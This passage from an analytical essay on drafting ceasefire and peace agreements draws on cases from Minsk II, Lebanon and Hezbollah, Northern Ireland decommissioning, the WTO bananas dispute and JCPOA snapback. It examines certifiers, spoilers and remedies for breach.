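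Kyiv wanted security first, objecting that this order meant voting in areas its armed opponents controlled while Russia could still send soldiers and weapons across the border. The separatists could answer that if Ukraine closed the border before they had any political guarantees, its army could surround them. The text favours Russia on the border, since it plainly puts the elections first. But it also required a ceasefire, which never fully held, and elections that met OSCE standards, which would have been very hard to hold in those circumstances, so each side could point to an unmet condition.

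Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, suggested a neat way to settle whether the elections or the law giving the areas special status should come first. The law would take effect provisionally when the polls closed, and permanently if the OSCE judged the elections free and fair. The Steinmeier formula did not address the border or the foreign troops, however. When President Volodymyr Zelensky accepted it in October 2019, protesters in Kyiv denounced it as capitulation, and he insisted that no vote would take place until the troops had left. The elections were never held. In February 2022 President Vladimir Putin recognised the separatist republics, declared that the Minsk agreements no longer existed, and invaded.

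If point 10 had begun "Russia shall withdraw", Ukraine would have had a much stronger case, but Russia would almost certainly have refused to sign it. The vague version helped reduce the fighting from its level in early 2015, but it also let Russia, the state with the most power to carry out the agreement, blame others for seven years for the agreement's failure.

### Lebanon promises to restrain Hezbollah

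The Lebanese state signed for Hezbollah, an armed group it openly opposed, in the truce that halted the group's 2024 war with Israel. The truce took effect on 27 November 2024, and the French and American ambassadors to the UN sent its terms to the Security Council in *Letter dated 29 November 2024* (de Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield, 2024). Under those terms, Lebanon "will prevent" Hezbollah and other armed groups from carrying out operations against Israel, and Israel will carry out no "offensive" operations in Lebanon. Israel was to withdraw in phases within 60 days while the Lebanese army deployed in the south. Both states kept their right of self-defence.

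A monitoring body called the Mechanism was to "monitor, verify, and assist in ensuring enforcement". The United States chaired it, France took part, and the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, UNIFIL, hosted it. Israel and Lebanon could report violations to it, but the text gave it no power to decide whether an Israeli strike was defensive or whether Lebanon had disarmed an area. Israel struck targets in Lebanon almost daily, saying it was stopping Hezbollah from rearming. It also kept five hilltop posts after the extended deadline for its withdrawal passed in February 2025. Lebanon called the strikes and the posts violations.

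In January 2026 the Lebanese army announced that it had completed the first phase of disarming Hezbollah, south of the Litani River. *Israel warns Lebanese army efforts to disarm Hezbollah encouraging but not sufficient* (The National, 2026) reports that Israel called this encouraging but "far from sufficient". It also reports that UNIFIL had seen nothing to support Israel's claims of rearmament. Levitt (2026) writes in *Operationalizing the Trilateral Framework Agreement* that army commanders refused to search private homes that Israeli and American officials had asked them to inspect, and that officers sometimes gave Hezbollah time to move its weapons first. He adds that the army preferred to be judged by how many patrols and inspections it carried out rather than by how many weapons it destroyed.

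These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because peacekeepers will not see weapons in houses that nobody searches. Levitt's charges also show how due diligence would apply. Lebanon's army might reasonably decline a battle with Hezbollah that could start a civil war, particularly when about half the soldiers assigned to the south were out of uniform and working second jobs at any given time. Those reasons would not excuse warning Hezbollah of a search.

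On 2 March 2026, days after the US-Israeli attack on Iran, Hezbollah fired missiles and drones at northern Israel, and Israel invaded Lebanon. By the end of June, the war had killed more than 4,250 people in Lebanon and Israeli troops occupied about a fifth of the country, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the fraught Israel-Lebanon accord that critics say was built to fail* (2026).

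The negotiators have since tried several ways of wording Lebanon's responsibility for Hezbollah.

| Date | Wording on Hezbollah | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Lebanon "will prevent" its operations against Israel | Obligation of result |
| April 2026 | Lebanon "will take meaningful steps to prevent" its attacks | Obligation of conduct |
| 3 June 2026 | The ceasefire is "contingent on a complete cessation" of its fire | Condition that depends on an absent group |
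| 26 June 2026 | Lebanon will "achieve" its complete, verified disarmament | Obligation of result, with no date |

The April wording, in Jewish Virtual Library's *Ten Day Cessation of Hostilities to Enable Peace Negotiations* (2026), was more realistic than the promise of 2024, but nobody defined what counted as a meaningful step. The June ceasefire was too strict, because a single rocket from Hezbollah, which had promised nothing, could release Israel from it. AP's *What to know about the deal between Israel and Lebanon* (2026) notes that Hezbollah took no official part in the talks and that its leader, Naim Kassem, denounced the result.

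### Peace on behalf of absent allies

The US–Iran memorandum followed two weeks later. In article 1 of the text published by Iran Watch, the two governments "and their allies in the current war" declare, "by signing", that military operations have ended on all fronts. The text does not list the allies. Under the law of treaties, an agreement cannot impose a duty on a state without its consent, so article 1 did not bind Israel.

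The clause makes more sense if each signatory was promising that its own allies would comply. Iran relied on this reading when, as Mint reports, it treated Israel's continued operations in Lebanon as a breach. But the same reading required Iran to secure compliance from Hezbollah, which, according to Levitt, launched rockets as the memorandum was about to take effect and later fired on Israeli positions. The text doesn't settle whether each patron guaranteed its ally's conduct or only had to press for restraint. Washington could have promised to withhold certain munitions as long as Israel kept striking Lebanon, and Tehran could have promised to stop sending money and weapons as long as Hezbollah kept firing. Both governments would have found those promises harder to make.

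On 26 June the United States signed a second text on the same war, with Israel and Lebanon. The framework, reproduced by Center for Israel Education (2026), lets Israeli troops "progressively redeploy" as Lebanon disarms Hezbollah and a verifier confirms it. Iran could now cite the memorandum to demand an immediate end to Israeli operations, while Israel could cite the framework to justify keeping its troops in place. Lebanon's government had reason to prefer the second text because it did not want Tehran negotiating on its behalf.

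The framework starts with two pilot zones, a sensible way to test a weak army. But accounts of its security annex leave it unclear who does the dangerous work of clearing them. Levitt expects Israeli troops to clear each zone before Lebanese soldiers take over. According to Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026), the annex has the Lebanese army "lead the implementation" of disarmament. If a hidden bunker turns up a month after the handover, each army could blame the other for missing it.

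On 21 July Lebanese soldiers entered the town of Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh after Israeli forces had left, according to Reuters' *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026). Five days later the Lebanese army accused Israel of obstructing further deployments. In August Lebanon and Israel agreed on a shortlist of countries that might send troops to verify Hezbollah's disarmament (Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia), according to people familiar with the talks cited in *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026). By late November the two states were still discussing how to monitor the pilot zones, and rescuers were recovering bodies in Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh after new Israeli strikes, according to Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit south Lebanon ahead of talks*.

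Israel and Lebanon now disagree about the order of steps as well as control. Magid (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Israeli, Lebanese military officials to meet next week*, that Israel argues Lebanon is doing too little to disarm Hezbollah, while Lebanon argues that Israeli operations undermine its efforts. Libnanews' *Liban-Israël : des pourparlers militaires envisagés* reports that the two sides have announced no new zones and no timetable for withdrawal. UNIFIL's mandate ends on 31 December, so southern Lebanon may lose its monitors before new ones arrive.

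### Keeping one attack from ending everything

Some attackers want the agreement itself to fail. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman defined these spoilers as leaders and parties who believe a negotiated peace threatens their power, interests or worldview, and who use violence to undermine it. He distinguished limited spoilers, who have specific grievances, from greedy ones, whose demands grow or shrink with the risks, and total ones, who want complete power and will not compromise. A concession might satisfy limited spoilers, but total spoilers have to be defeated, or the peace process has to go on without them. In Cambodia, the UN held elections in 1993 although the Khmer Rouge had refused to disarm and boycotted the vote.

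The three kinds of spoiler are hard to tell apart during the fighting. Kassem's stated aim is an Israeli withdrawal, which sounds limited, but Israel regards Hezbollah as an existential threat. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major (2007) argued that spoilers' opportunities and relative power matter more than their type. Their argument is more useful to a drafter, who can change what an attack achieves but not what Kassem wants.

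An attack damages an agreement by changing what the victim believes about its partner. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter (2002) argued that sabotage works best when the victim thinks the partner could have stopped it. An attack is stronger evidence of bad faith when the partner is capable of preventing it. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is trying to restrain the River Guard. If B is strong, suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 10 per cent when B tries and 80 per cent when it doesn't. After an attack, A should lower its estimate of the chance that B was trying to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80), or 11 per cent. If B is so weak that the chance of an attack is 60 per cent even when it tries, A should lower its estimate only to 43 per cent.

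So the text should give an honest B a quick way to distinguish itself from a dishonest one. For example:

> An attack from territory that B holds counts as B's unless, within 72 hours, B opens the launch site to the commission and detains the attackers or shows why it cannot. Meanwhile, only A's current withdrawal step pauses, for at most ten days. A may end the agreement if the commission attributes four attacks to B in one calendar month.

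The limit of four attacks a month is meant to separate bad luck from bad faith. Suppose that attacks arrive at random, averaging one a month when B tries to prevent them and four when B ignores them. Even if B never rebutted the presumption, an honest B would reach the limit in only 2 per cent of months, while a B that ignored attacks would reach it in 57 per cent. If one attack were enough to end the agreement, an honest B would have a 63 per cent chance of losing it in the first month.

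A dishonest B could respond by allowing exactly three attacks a month, so B should also forfeit part of a deposit for each attributed attack. A single massacre needs a separate rule, because no government could tell its citizens to wait for three more attacks. The self-defence clause must let A's soldiers fire at a crew that is firing at them, but it also needs a limit. If A may bomb whatever it considers a future threat, one rocket can still restart the war, whatever the commission decides about B.

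## Choosing who decides whether a condition has been met

In the fuller version of the invented clause, A withdraws after three neutral officers report that B has handed in its weapons. Suppose two of the officers are satisfied and the third is not, or the deadline passes without a report. The clause says who certifies compliance but gives no voting rule, so A can argue that the officers have not reported, and B can argue that two out of three is enough.

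### Five kinds of certifier

Certifiers differ mainly in who can stop them from reaching a finding.

| Certifier | Who can block a finding | Usual time | If no finding comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party for itself | Nobody | Hours or days | Each side acts on its own view |
| Joint commission, by consensus | Either party | No limit unless the text sets one | The side waiting for the finding keeps waiting |
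| Joint commission with a neutral casting vote | The chair, by abstaining, or a party that stays away | Days or weeks | The same, unless the text has a default |
| Outside monitor that only reports | Whoever controls its access or renews its mandate | About a day per incident | Each side draws its own conclusion |
| Outside body whose ruling binds | Whoever holds the evidence | Days for a monitor on the spot, years for a court | The side that had to prove its case loses |

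Letting each side judge for itself whether a condition has been met is fast, and it suits steps that are visible by satellite and that either side can reverse. It fails when the two sides disagree, as they did over the US–Iran memorandum.

Under a consensus rule, the accused party can veto a finding against itself. The Military Armistice Commission set up in Korea in 1953 had five officers from each side and no neutral member, so it could relay complaints but rarely resolve them. The joint commission of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal also took most decisions by consensus. Such a rule can still be useful, because many incidents are accidents that both sides would like to explain.

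A neutral chair can break a tie only by voting. The 1949 armistice between Israel and Jordan had a commission of two delegates from each side and a UN chairman. In March 1954 gunmen killed eleven people on an Israeli bus at Scorpion Pass in the Negev desert. Israel asked the commission to blame Jordan, and the chairman, Elmo Hutchison, abstained because the evidence did not show where the killers had come from. Israel walked out of the commission. Abstaining was probably the honest answer, but a drafter should give a chair a better way to express such doubt, such as a finding of "not proven" with a date for reopening the case.

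Binding rulings, which the head of the Aceh mission could issue, avoid a tie, but a party can still ignore them. In 2002 a boundary commission placed the town of Badme, where the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea had started, in Eritrea. Both countries had agreed to treat the commission's decisions as final, but Ethiopia did not accept the ruling until 2018.

The voting rule also matters within a neutral body. Suppose each of the three officers judges B's disarmament correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. If a report certifying disarmament needs all three votes, B gets it 73 per cent of the time when it has disarmed and 0.1 per cent of the time when it has not. If two votes are enough, the figures are 97 and 2.8 per cent. The officers visit the same depots and read the same lists, so their errors will overlap and the difference between the two rules will be smaller.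 Unanimity still makes sense for a step that nobody can undo, and a majority vote for other steps.

The rule on silence decides which side gains from obstruction. If silence means that B has not disarmed, A has a reason to delay the officers at a checkpoint. If silence means that B has disarmed, B has a reason to lose the keys to a depot. The default should therefore depend on who caused the delay:

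> The commission decides by two votes out of three. If it has not decided within fourteen days, the chair decides alone within the next three days. If a party has kept the commission out of a place, the commission presumes against that party.

### Northern Ireland's duty to "use any influence"

The 1998 Belfast Agreement ended most of a thirty-year conflict between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had the largest illegal arsenal, was not a party to the agreement, but Sinn Féin, the political party linked to the IRA, was. In the text, published as the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, the participants promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve the disarmament of all paramilitary groups within two years of the referendums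 on the agreement. Voters approved it on 22 May 1998, so the deadline was 22 May 2000.

The clause combines an obligation of conduct with a deadline for a result. Sinn Féin could say that it had used its influence and had no further obligation, while unionists read the two years as a deadline for disarmament. The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning would monitor and verify progress on disarmament, but the agreement did not make Sinn Féin's seats in government depend on the commission's findings.

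David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, entered a power-sharing government with Sinn Féin in December 1999, expecting the IRA to start disarming by 31 January. Cadwallader and Markey reported that Trimble said the American mediator George Mitchell had accepted that date, while Sinn Féin denied that anyone had set a deadline. The disarmament commission could not settle the dispute. In a statement carried by The Irish Echo, it warned that finishing by 22 May would soon be logistically impossible and added that "decommissioning is a voluntary act". The British government suspended the new government in February 2000, and 22 May passed without the IRA destroying a weapon.

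In May 2000 the IRA offered, as an intermediate step, to let two foreign politicians inspect some of its arms dumps in secret. They were Martti Ahtisaari, who later mediated in Aceh, and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. The offer alone brought Trimble back into government by the end of the month. The two men reported on their first inspection in June, and after a second visit in October they confirmed that nobody had used the weapons, although the IRA could have reopened the dumps at any time. The commission still had nothing to certify. According to KentOnline's *Decommissioning chairman wanted to quit in 2001 after slow progress*, which draws on state papers, a deputy to the commission's chairman called the wait "an exasperating experience", and the commissioners did not want to stay in Belfast beyond September. The IRA first destroyed arms in October 2001, after Trimble had resigned.

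### What secrecy bought and what it cost

The regulations let the IRA decide how much the commission could reveal. On 21 October 2003 the parties tried to complete a staged exchange in a single day. The IRA would destroy weapons, the commission would confirm it, and Trimble would then say he was willing to return to government, which London had suspended again a year earlier. General John de Chastelain, the Canadian who chaired the commission, told reporters that the arms included "light, medium and heavy" items and that the quantity was "considerably larger" than the time before, according to CAIN's *Statement by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD), 21 October 2003* (2003). The Economist's *It was all wrong on the night* (2003) adds that he had told the two prime ministers more, but they could not repeat it.

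Trimble stopped the sequence even though the IRA had acted and the certifier had confirmed it. He conceded, in The Irish Times' *Full text of David Trimble's statement*, that the IRA might have destroyed a substantial amount, but said there had been no "adequate report". He had to persuade suspicious voters, who had been given only three adjectives describing what was destroyed. A month later his party lost its lead among unionists to the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which was more hostile to the agreement. In December 2004 a deal with the DUP collapsed over its demand for photographs.

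In September 2005 the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning reported that the IRA had disarmed completely. According to the text in The Irish Times' *IICD report*, the commission based this finding on the word of the IRA's representative and on an inventory that matched estimates by the British and Irish security forces. In CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), the commissioners said that they had counted and weighed the arms and that two of them had handled every weapon, though the law forbade them to record serial numbers. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many calibres, which suggested to them that IRA members had emptied small caches all over the country.

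The match with the estimates was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimates were ranges. As a hypothetical example, if the police estimate that a group has 800 to 1,200 rifles, a delivery of 900 matches the estimate even if 300 are still buried. De Chastelain accepted that he could not be certain the IRA had kept nothing back.

Two clergymen, the Methodist minister Harold Good and the Catholic priest Alec Reid, had also watched the IRA destroy weapons. They were "certain, utterly certain" that the report was accurate, according to Phoblacht's *Clergymen "utterly certain" of IRA move* (2005), published in Sinn Féin's newspaper. Ian Paisley, the DUP's leader, objected that the IRA had approved them. Even witnesses chosen by Paisley could have confirmed only that the IRA had destroyed the weapons it brought, not that it had brought all of them. Photographs would have had the same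 limit. A published inventory set against published estimates would have been more useful for judging whether the IRA had kept any weapons.

De Chastelain said he had pressed the IRA for years to be more open, and that without confidentiality there would probably have been no disarmament at all. The IRA did not want to look defeated. It had an obvious interest in saying it would never accept photographs, but its refusal also lost Sinn Féin the return to government that the failed 2004 deal would have brought, which makes de Chastelain's judgement fairly credible.

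The secrecy also continued after its original purpose had ended. In 2005 he said that the commission would give the two governments its inventory when all the groups had finished disarming, and that the public would eventually see it. The main loyalist groups, the armed groups on the unionist side, disarmed in 2009 and 2010. But the commission then withheld the inventory because the details might encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed and deter others from disarming. The US State Department keeps the records, according to Paterson's 2011 *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*.

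### A second commission that could speak

In January 2004 the British and Irish governments set up a separate Independent Monitoring Commission. Its four members usually reported twice a year on each paramilitary group's activities, including killings, beatings, robberies and recruitment. They relied heavily on police and intelligence sources, so they did not need the IRA's permission to publish. They could also recommend penalties, and after their first report the British government cut public funding to Sinn Féin. Sinn Féin dismissed the commission as a mouthpiece for British intelligence.

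The two commissions soon gave different accounts. In January 2006 the disarmament commission said it had followed up new security assessments about IRA arms and stood by its finding, according to The Irish Times' *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*. Two weeks later the monitoring commission said it had received reports that the IRA had kept a range of weapons. It added that the amount was small compared with what the IRA had destroyed and did not cast doubt on the leadership's decision to give up violence.

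That second judgement mattered more to unionists, who cared about stored rifles mainly as a sign of what the IRA intended. In October 2006 the monitoring commission reported that the IRA had disbanded the units that bought weapons and trained recruits. The DUP entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007, after Sinn Féin had also agreed to support the police. The peace held even though a British government assessment found in 2015 that the IRA still had access to some weapons.

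So one commission had access but could not say much, while the other was free to speak but had no access. Splitting the job this way worked better than relying on either commission alone would have, although the second one arrived six years late. A drafter who must accept secrecy can at least settle beforehand what the certifier will publish, and show that wording to whoever must act on it. If Trimble had seen the phrase "light, medium and heavy" a week earlier, he could have said, before the IRA destroyed anything, that it would not be enough.

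### Counting without blaming in Ukraine

The OSCE, whose representative had signed Minsk II, had almost the opposite problem in eastern Ukraine. Its unarmed civilian Special Monitoring Mission, which worked there from March 2014 until 2022, published a great deal but did not decide whether the parties had complied. It recorded roughly 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and 300,000 in 2019. A single explosion or burst of gunfire could count as a violation, so the totals measure the amount of firing better than the damage it caused.

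The OSCE mission's daily reports gave the time, direction and distance of the firing, and often the direction from which a shell had hit a house. They did not name the side that had broken the ceasefire. The OSCE's 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine, decide by consensus, so Russia could veto the mission's mandate. The separatists also controlled its access to their territory and often turned patrols back. A careful reader could sometimes work out who had fired, but each government could quote the same report against the other.

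A separate joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers was supposed to follow up on incidents. After Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017, no body could usefully act on the incident count.

The mission still had some value. Its monitors arranged local truces so that engineers could repair water and power lines. In July 2020 the two sides agreed on stricter orders to their troops, and recorded violations fell steeply within days. That was good evidence that commanders on both sides could stop most of the shooting when they wanted to, which no single incident report could have established. Naming culprits might have put more pressure on them, but it might also have ended the mission years earlier. Russia blocked the mission's renewal in March 2022, a month after the full-scale invasion.

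### Do better agreements last longer?

Cases like these cannot show whether commissions and monitors help in general. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examined 48 ceasefires in wars between states since the Second World War. It used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that war returns at each moment, given that peace has lasted until then. Stronger agreements were associated with longer peace after controlling for the cost of the war, the decisiveness of victory, the balance of power and other factors. The terms that mattered included joint commissions for resolving disputes, demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and explicit guarantees from outsiders.

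As with Aceh, agreements may only reflect how badly the parties want peace. They will look more useful than they are if the best ones go to easy conflicts, and less useful, possibly even harmful, if the best ones go to hard conflicts. Suppose that there are fifty hard wars and fifty easy ones, that half of the hundred get a commission, and that a commission cuts the chance of renewed war by ten percentage points, from 60 to 50 per cent after hard wars and from 20 to 10 per cent after easy ones.

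| Wars that get a commission | War returns with one | War returns without one | What a simple comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hard, 10 easy | 42% | 28% | 14 points worse |
| 25 hard, 25 easy | 30% | 40% | 10 points better |
| 10 hard, 40 easy | 18% | 52% | 34 points better |

Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004) finds that states usually invest more in an agreement when peace is hardest to keep, which is closer to the first row. If so, her results probably understate the benefit. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, she took the same approach to civil wars, identifying which wars attract peacekeepers and then controlling for those features. Peacekeeping still made peace more stable. But researchers can only control for what they can measure, and nobody has a good measure of how much two governments privately want to stop fighting.

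Chiba (2015), in *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?*, dealt with this more directly, using wars that ended between 1914 and 2001. He modeled the strength of the agreement and the length of the peace together, allowing unmeasured causes to affect both. Stronger agreements still made peace last longer. He also let their effect change over time. Just after a war, both sides have a similar idea of who would win the next one, so the text of the agreement matters little. It matters more later, when some shock may have made them disagree.

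The results for civil wars conflict. *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty, 2017) found that parties carry out more of an accord when it contains three safeguards: temporary power-sharing, dispute resolution and verification. A later article by the same researchers, *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace*, followed 34 comprehensive post-Cold War accords for up to ten years each. The signatories returned to armed conflict in ten cases. Peace was shorter where a verification mechanism had operated, a statistically significant difference that surprised the researchers.

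They suggest that verification can supply evidence of bad faith. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge believed that UN monitors were scrutinising its disarmament while overlooking its opponents' fake disarmament, and it stopped cooperating within eight months. That may be part of the explanation, but the design of the test also matters. The model controls for how fully the parties carried out the accord's reforms, which is closely related to what verification improved in the 2017 study. Because the model compares accords with equal progress, it leaves out much of the good that verification might do by producing that progress. Wars with deep mistrust are also more likely to need inspectors, as in the first row of the table.

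The omitted benefit could be large. By the article's formula, each extra percentage point of implementation lowers the estimated risk of renewed conflict at any moment by 9 per cent, which in this model corresponds to peace lasting about 4 per cent longer. The article itself describes the effect as peace lasting 9 per cent longer. Either figure would compound to a large effect over ten or twenty points, but ten relapses are weak evidence for an estimate with so many controls.

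*Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements* (2023) points out that earlier civil war research tended to study agreements from the last stage of a peace process. Its samples therefore leave out the many ceasefires that parties sign before then, when they trust each other least. The data on the 34 accords also record only whether a verification mechanism operated, so a drafter cannot use them to judge whether its members should decide by consensus, by majority or through a neutral chair.

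## Setting sanctions and relief when a breach is disputed

If an agreement doesn't specify what A may do after a certifier finds that B has broken it, A has to rely on general international law, which restricts A more than governments tend to assume.

### Responding to a breach without a clause

Under article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a material breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party suspend or terminate it, wholly or in part. A breach is material only if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. If B has hidden thirty rifles out of ten thousand, A can prove a breach but could hardly show that it is material. A must also normally give three months' notice, which is too slow for many disputes during a ceasefire. However, article 60, as reprinted by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organisation,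 preserves any rules on breach in the treaty itself, so the drafter can write more suitable ones.

For smaller breaches a state can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law allows in response to another state's breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out their limits in 2001. A must first call on B to comply and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, avoid force, and be reversible as far as possible. The purpose must be to bring B back into compliance, so A has to stop once B complies. If A was wrong about B's breach, A's countermeasures are themselves unlawful.

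Diplomats often prefer to argue more simply that one side need not perform because the other has not. Lawyers call this the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, and Iran's "commitment for commitment" of 2026 was a version of it. Contract law recognises such a right, but it is uncertain whether international law does.

### How the plea failed for Greece

Greece tried all three arguments against its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia. The two countries disputed the use of the name Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In a 1995 accord, Greece promised not to object to its neighbour joining an international organisation unless the organisation would call it something other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Greece objected anyway at a NATO summit in April 2008 because the name dispute was still unresolved, and NATO did not invite the country to join.

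In *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the International Court of Justice held by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken the accord. Greece had argued that even if it had, Macedonia had broken it first, citing bad-faith negotiations, hostile school textbooks, billboards showing an altered Greek flag, and a renamed airport. The Court found only one breach proved. The Macedonian army had used a prohibited symbol in 2004 and stopped that year after Greece complained.

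This single breach could not support any of the three defences. Displaying the symbol was not a material breach. Greece's objection could not be a countermeasure, because the violation had ended four years earlier. The non-performance plea failed because Greece could not show that its 2008 objection was a response to the 2004 breach.

Greece also accused Macedonia of planning to use its constitutional name inside NATO. The Court replied that the wording on names gave Greece an exception to its own promise but imposed no duty on Macedonia. Diplomats tend to blur this distinction between a condition and an obligation.

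The Court did not decide whether the plea exists in international law, because Greece had not met even the conditions it had itself proposed for the plea. Judge Bruno Simma, in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma*, thought the Court should have decided. He thought article 60 had absorbed the plea, and rightly, because states usually lack what parties in domestic law have, a court that can check whether a party is abusing the plea. If he is right, a state facing a minor breach can withhold its own performance only as a countermeasure or under a clause in the agreement.

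A party that withholds a step should therefore say so in writing at the time, naming the breach and the step. Greece gave its reasons years too late. But it faced few consequences for losing, because the Court declared it in breach without ordering it to do anything. Macedonia joined NATO only in 2020, after agreeing to change its name.

### Bananas and the order of retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has panels to decide disputes and lets the winner retaliate with tariffs if the loser does not comply. Its rules did not settle what happens when the loser changes its law and declares that it has complied.

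Article 21.5 of the WTO's dispute rules gives a panel 90 days to decide whether the loser's new law complies. Article 22 lets the winner get permission to retaliate within 30 days of the loser's deadline for complying. Permission is nearly automatic during that period, and the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* lists it among several automatic steps, because members can refuse only by consensus and the winner will not vote against itself. After 30 days, the winner might need every member's agreement, including the loser's. The winner may therefore lose its remedy if it waits for the panel, or punish a state that has already complied if it doesn't.

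In 1997 the WTO ruled against the European Communities (EC), the trading bloc now called the European Union, for import rules that favoured bananas from former colonies. The EC had until 1 January 1999 to comply. It rewrote its rules, but the United States said the new ones were still unlawful. According to the US trade representative's chronology, *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas*, the EC asked on 15 December 1998 for a panel to find that its new rules must be presumed lawful unless somebody challenged them. Three days later Ecuador, another complainant, asked for its own panel.

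In January 1999 the United States requested permission to retaliate against $520 million of European trade, without waiting for a panel to rule on whether the EC had complied. The EC objected to the amount, which sent that question to arbitrators. It also insisted that a panel had to rule on compliance first, because otherwise the winner of a dispute would be judging its own case. The United States replied that a losing country could then put off retaliation indefinitely by making small changes to its law, each of which would need a new panel. Both arguments were reasonable, and the treaty text supported both.

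The arbitrators were due to finish on 2 March but asked for more information. On 3 March the United States began requiring importers of certain European goods, such as handbags and bed linen, to post bonds covering duties of 100 per cent. In April the arbitrators, who were also the compliance panel, found that the new banana rules still broke WTO law and set the amount of retaliation at $191.4 million. The WTO authorised retaliation on 19 April. WTO's *European Communities* (1999) deals with the EC's request for a presumption of compliance, which the panel refused.

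The United States was right in the banana dispute, but it acted 47 days too early. The EC brought a case over the bonds and won a finding that the United States had sought redress without permission (WTO, *Report of the Panel*, 2001). On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body left member states to decide which of the two procedures comes first, and they have never agreed on an amendment.

Instead, the parties to later disputes have signed agreements on the order of proceedings. In one version, the winner waits for the compliance ruling, and the loser promises not to object that the 30-day deadline has passed. In the other, the winner immediately requests permission to retaliate, the loser challenges the amount, and both ask the arbitrators to pause until the compliance panel has ruled. Both versions preserve the winner's right to retaliate but prevent the winner from using it before the compliance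 ruling. Each needs the loser's signature, which is easier to get before the parties know who will lose.

These agreements also depend on a ruling eventually being issued. Cherie Taylor, a law professor, finds that losing states have exploited gaps in the rules to avoid compliance for long periods and sometimes permanently. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Zdravković's *The Relationship Between the DSU Articles 21(5) and 22* examines how this deadlock affects retaliation. If an agreement makes retaliation wait for an appeal, the losing state can now delay it indefinitely. Such an agreement needs a final date after which the winning state may retaliate based on the panel's ruling alone.

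### The 2015 Iran deal: relief after inspection, sanctions without a vote

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), wanted a penalty that an accused party's allies could not block. The parties were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July 2015 in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*.

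Iran had to act first. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabled the core of a reactor. The UN sanctions remained in force until the IAEA reported on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken these steps. The old sanctions resolutions ended when the Security Council received that report. This required no further vote, so no government could use one to demand more after Iran had made its concessions.

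The old sanctions could be restored through a procedure called snapback. To impose sanctions, the Council normally needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members. Under paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution, a "participant" in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If that resolution did not pass, the old sanctions returned. Russia or China could veto new sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would only bring the old ones back. The WTO has a similar rule, under which retaliation goes ahead unless the members agree to stop it.

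The deal also had a dispute procedure, with about two weeks of talks among officials, further talks among foreign ministers, and an optional opinion from a three-member board. Hickey (2020) calculated in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* that a complaint could lead to restored sanctions in as little as 65 days. The complaining state could stop the process if the parties resolved the issue within the Security Council's 30-day period.

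The mechanism suited complaints against Iran much better than complaints by Iran. Curtis and Lincy (2020), in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, point out that if Iran took an unresolved grievance to the Security Council, the likely result would be sanctions on Iran. When President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, Iran's only real remedy was to stop performing its own commitments, and it began exceeding the nuclear limits in 2019. Iran said it had first complained through the proper channels. The Europeans denied this, and Curtis and Lincy think the deal's text supports the Europeans. Even a perfect complaint would have given Iran only an excuse for its own breach.

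### The American attempt of 2020

On 20 August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States notified the Security Council of Iran's non-performance. It relied on paragraph 10 of resolution 2231, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and has no provision for removing a state that leaves. The argument against the United States was that the title of Trump's May 2018 memorandum included the words "Ceasing U.S. Participation".

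Thirteen of the fifteen Council members opposed the American claim. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, said it could take no further action without a consensus, and no draft resolution to continue the relief came to a vote. The United States replied that this made no difference, because sanctions returned unless the Council adopted such a draft. On 19 September it declared the sanctions restored. Almost every other government ignored the declaration, the UN did not revive its sanctions committee, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

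The negotiators had removed the vote on whether to punish Iran, but someone still had to decide whether a valid notification had arrived, and the resolution did not specify who. One more sentence in paragraph 10, under which a state would lose the right to trigger snapback on the day it left the deal, would have settled the matter.

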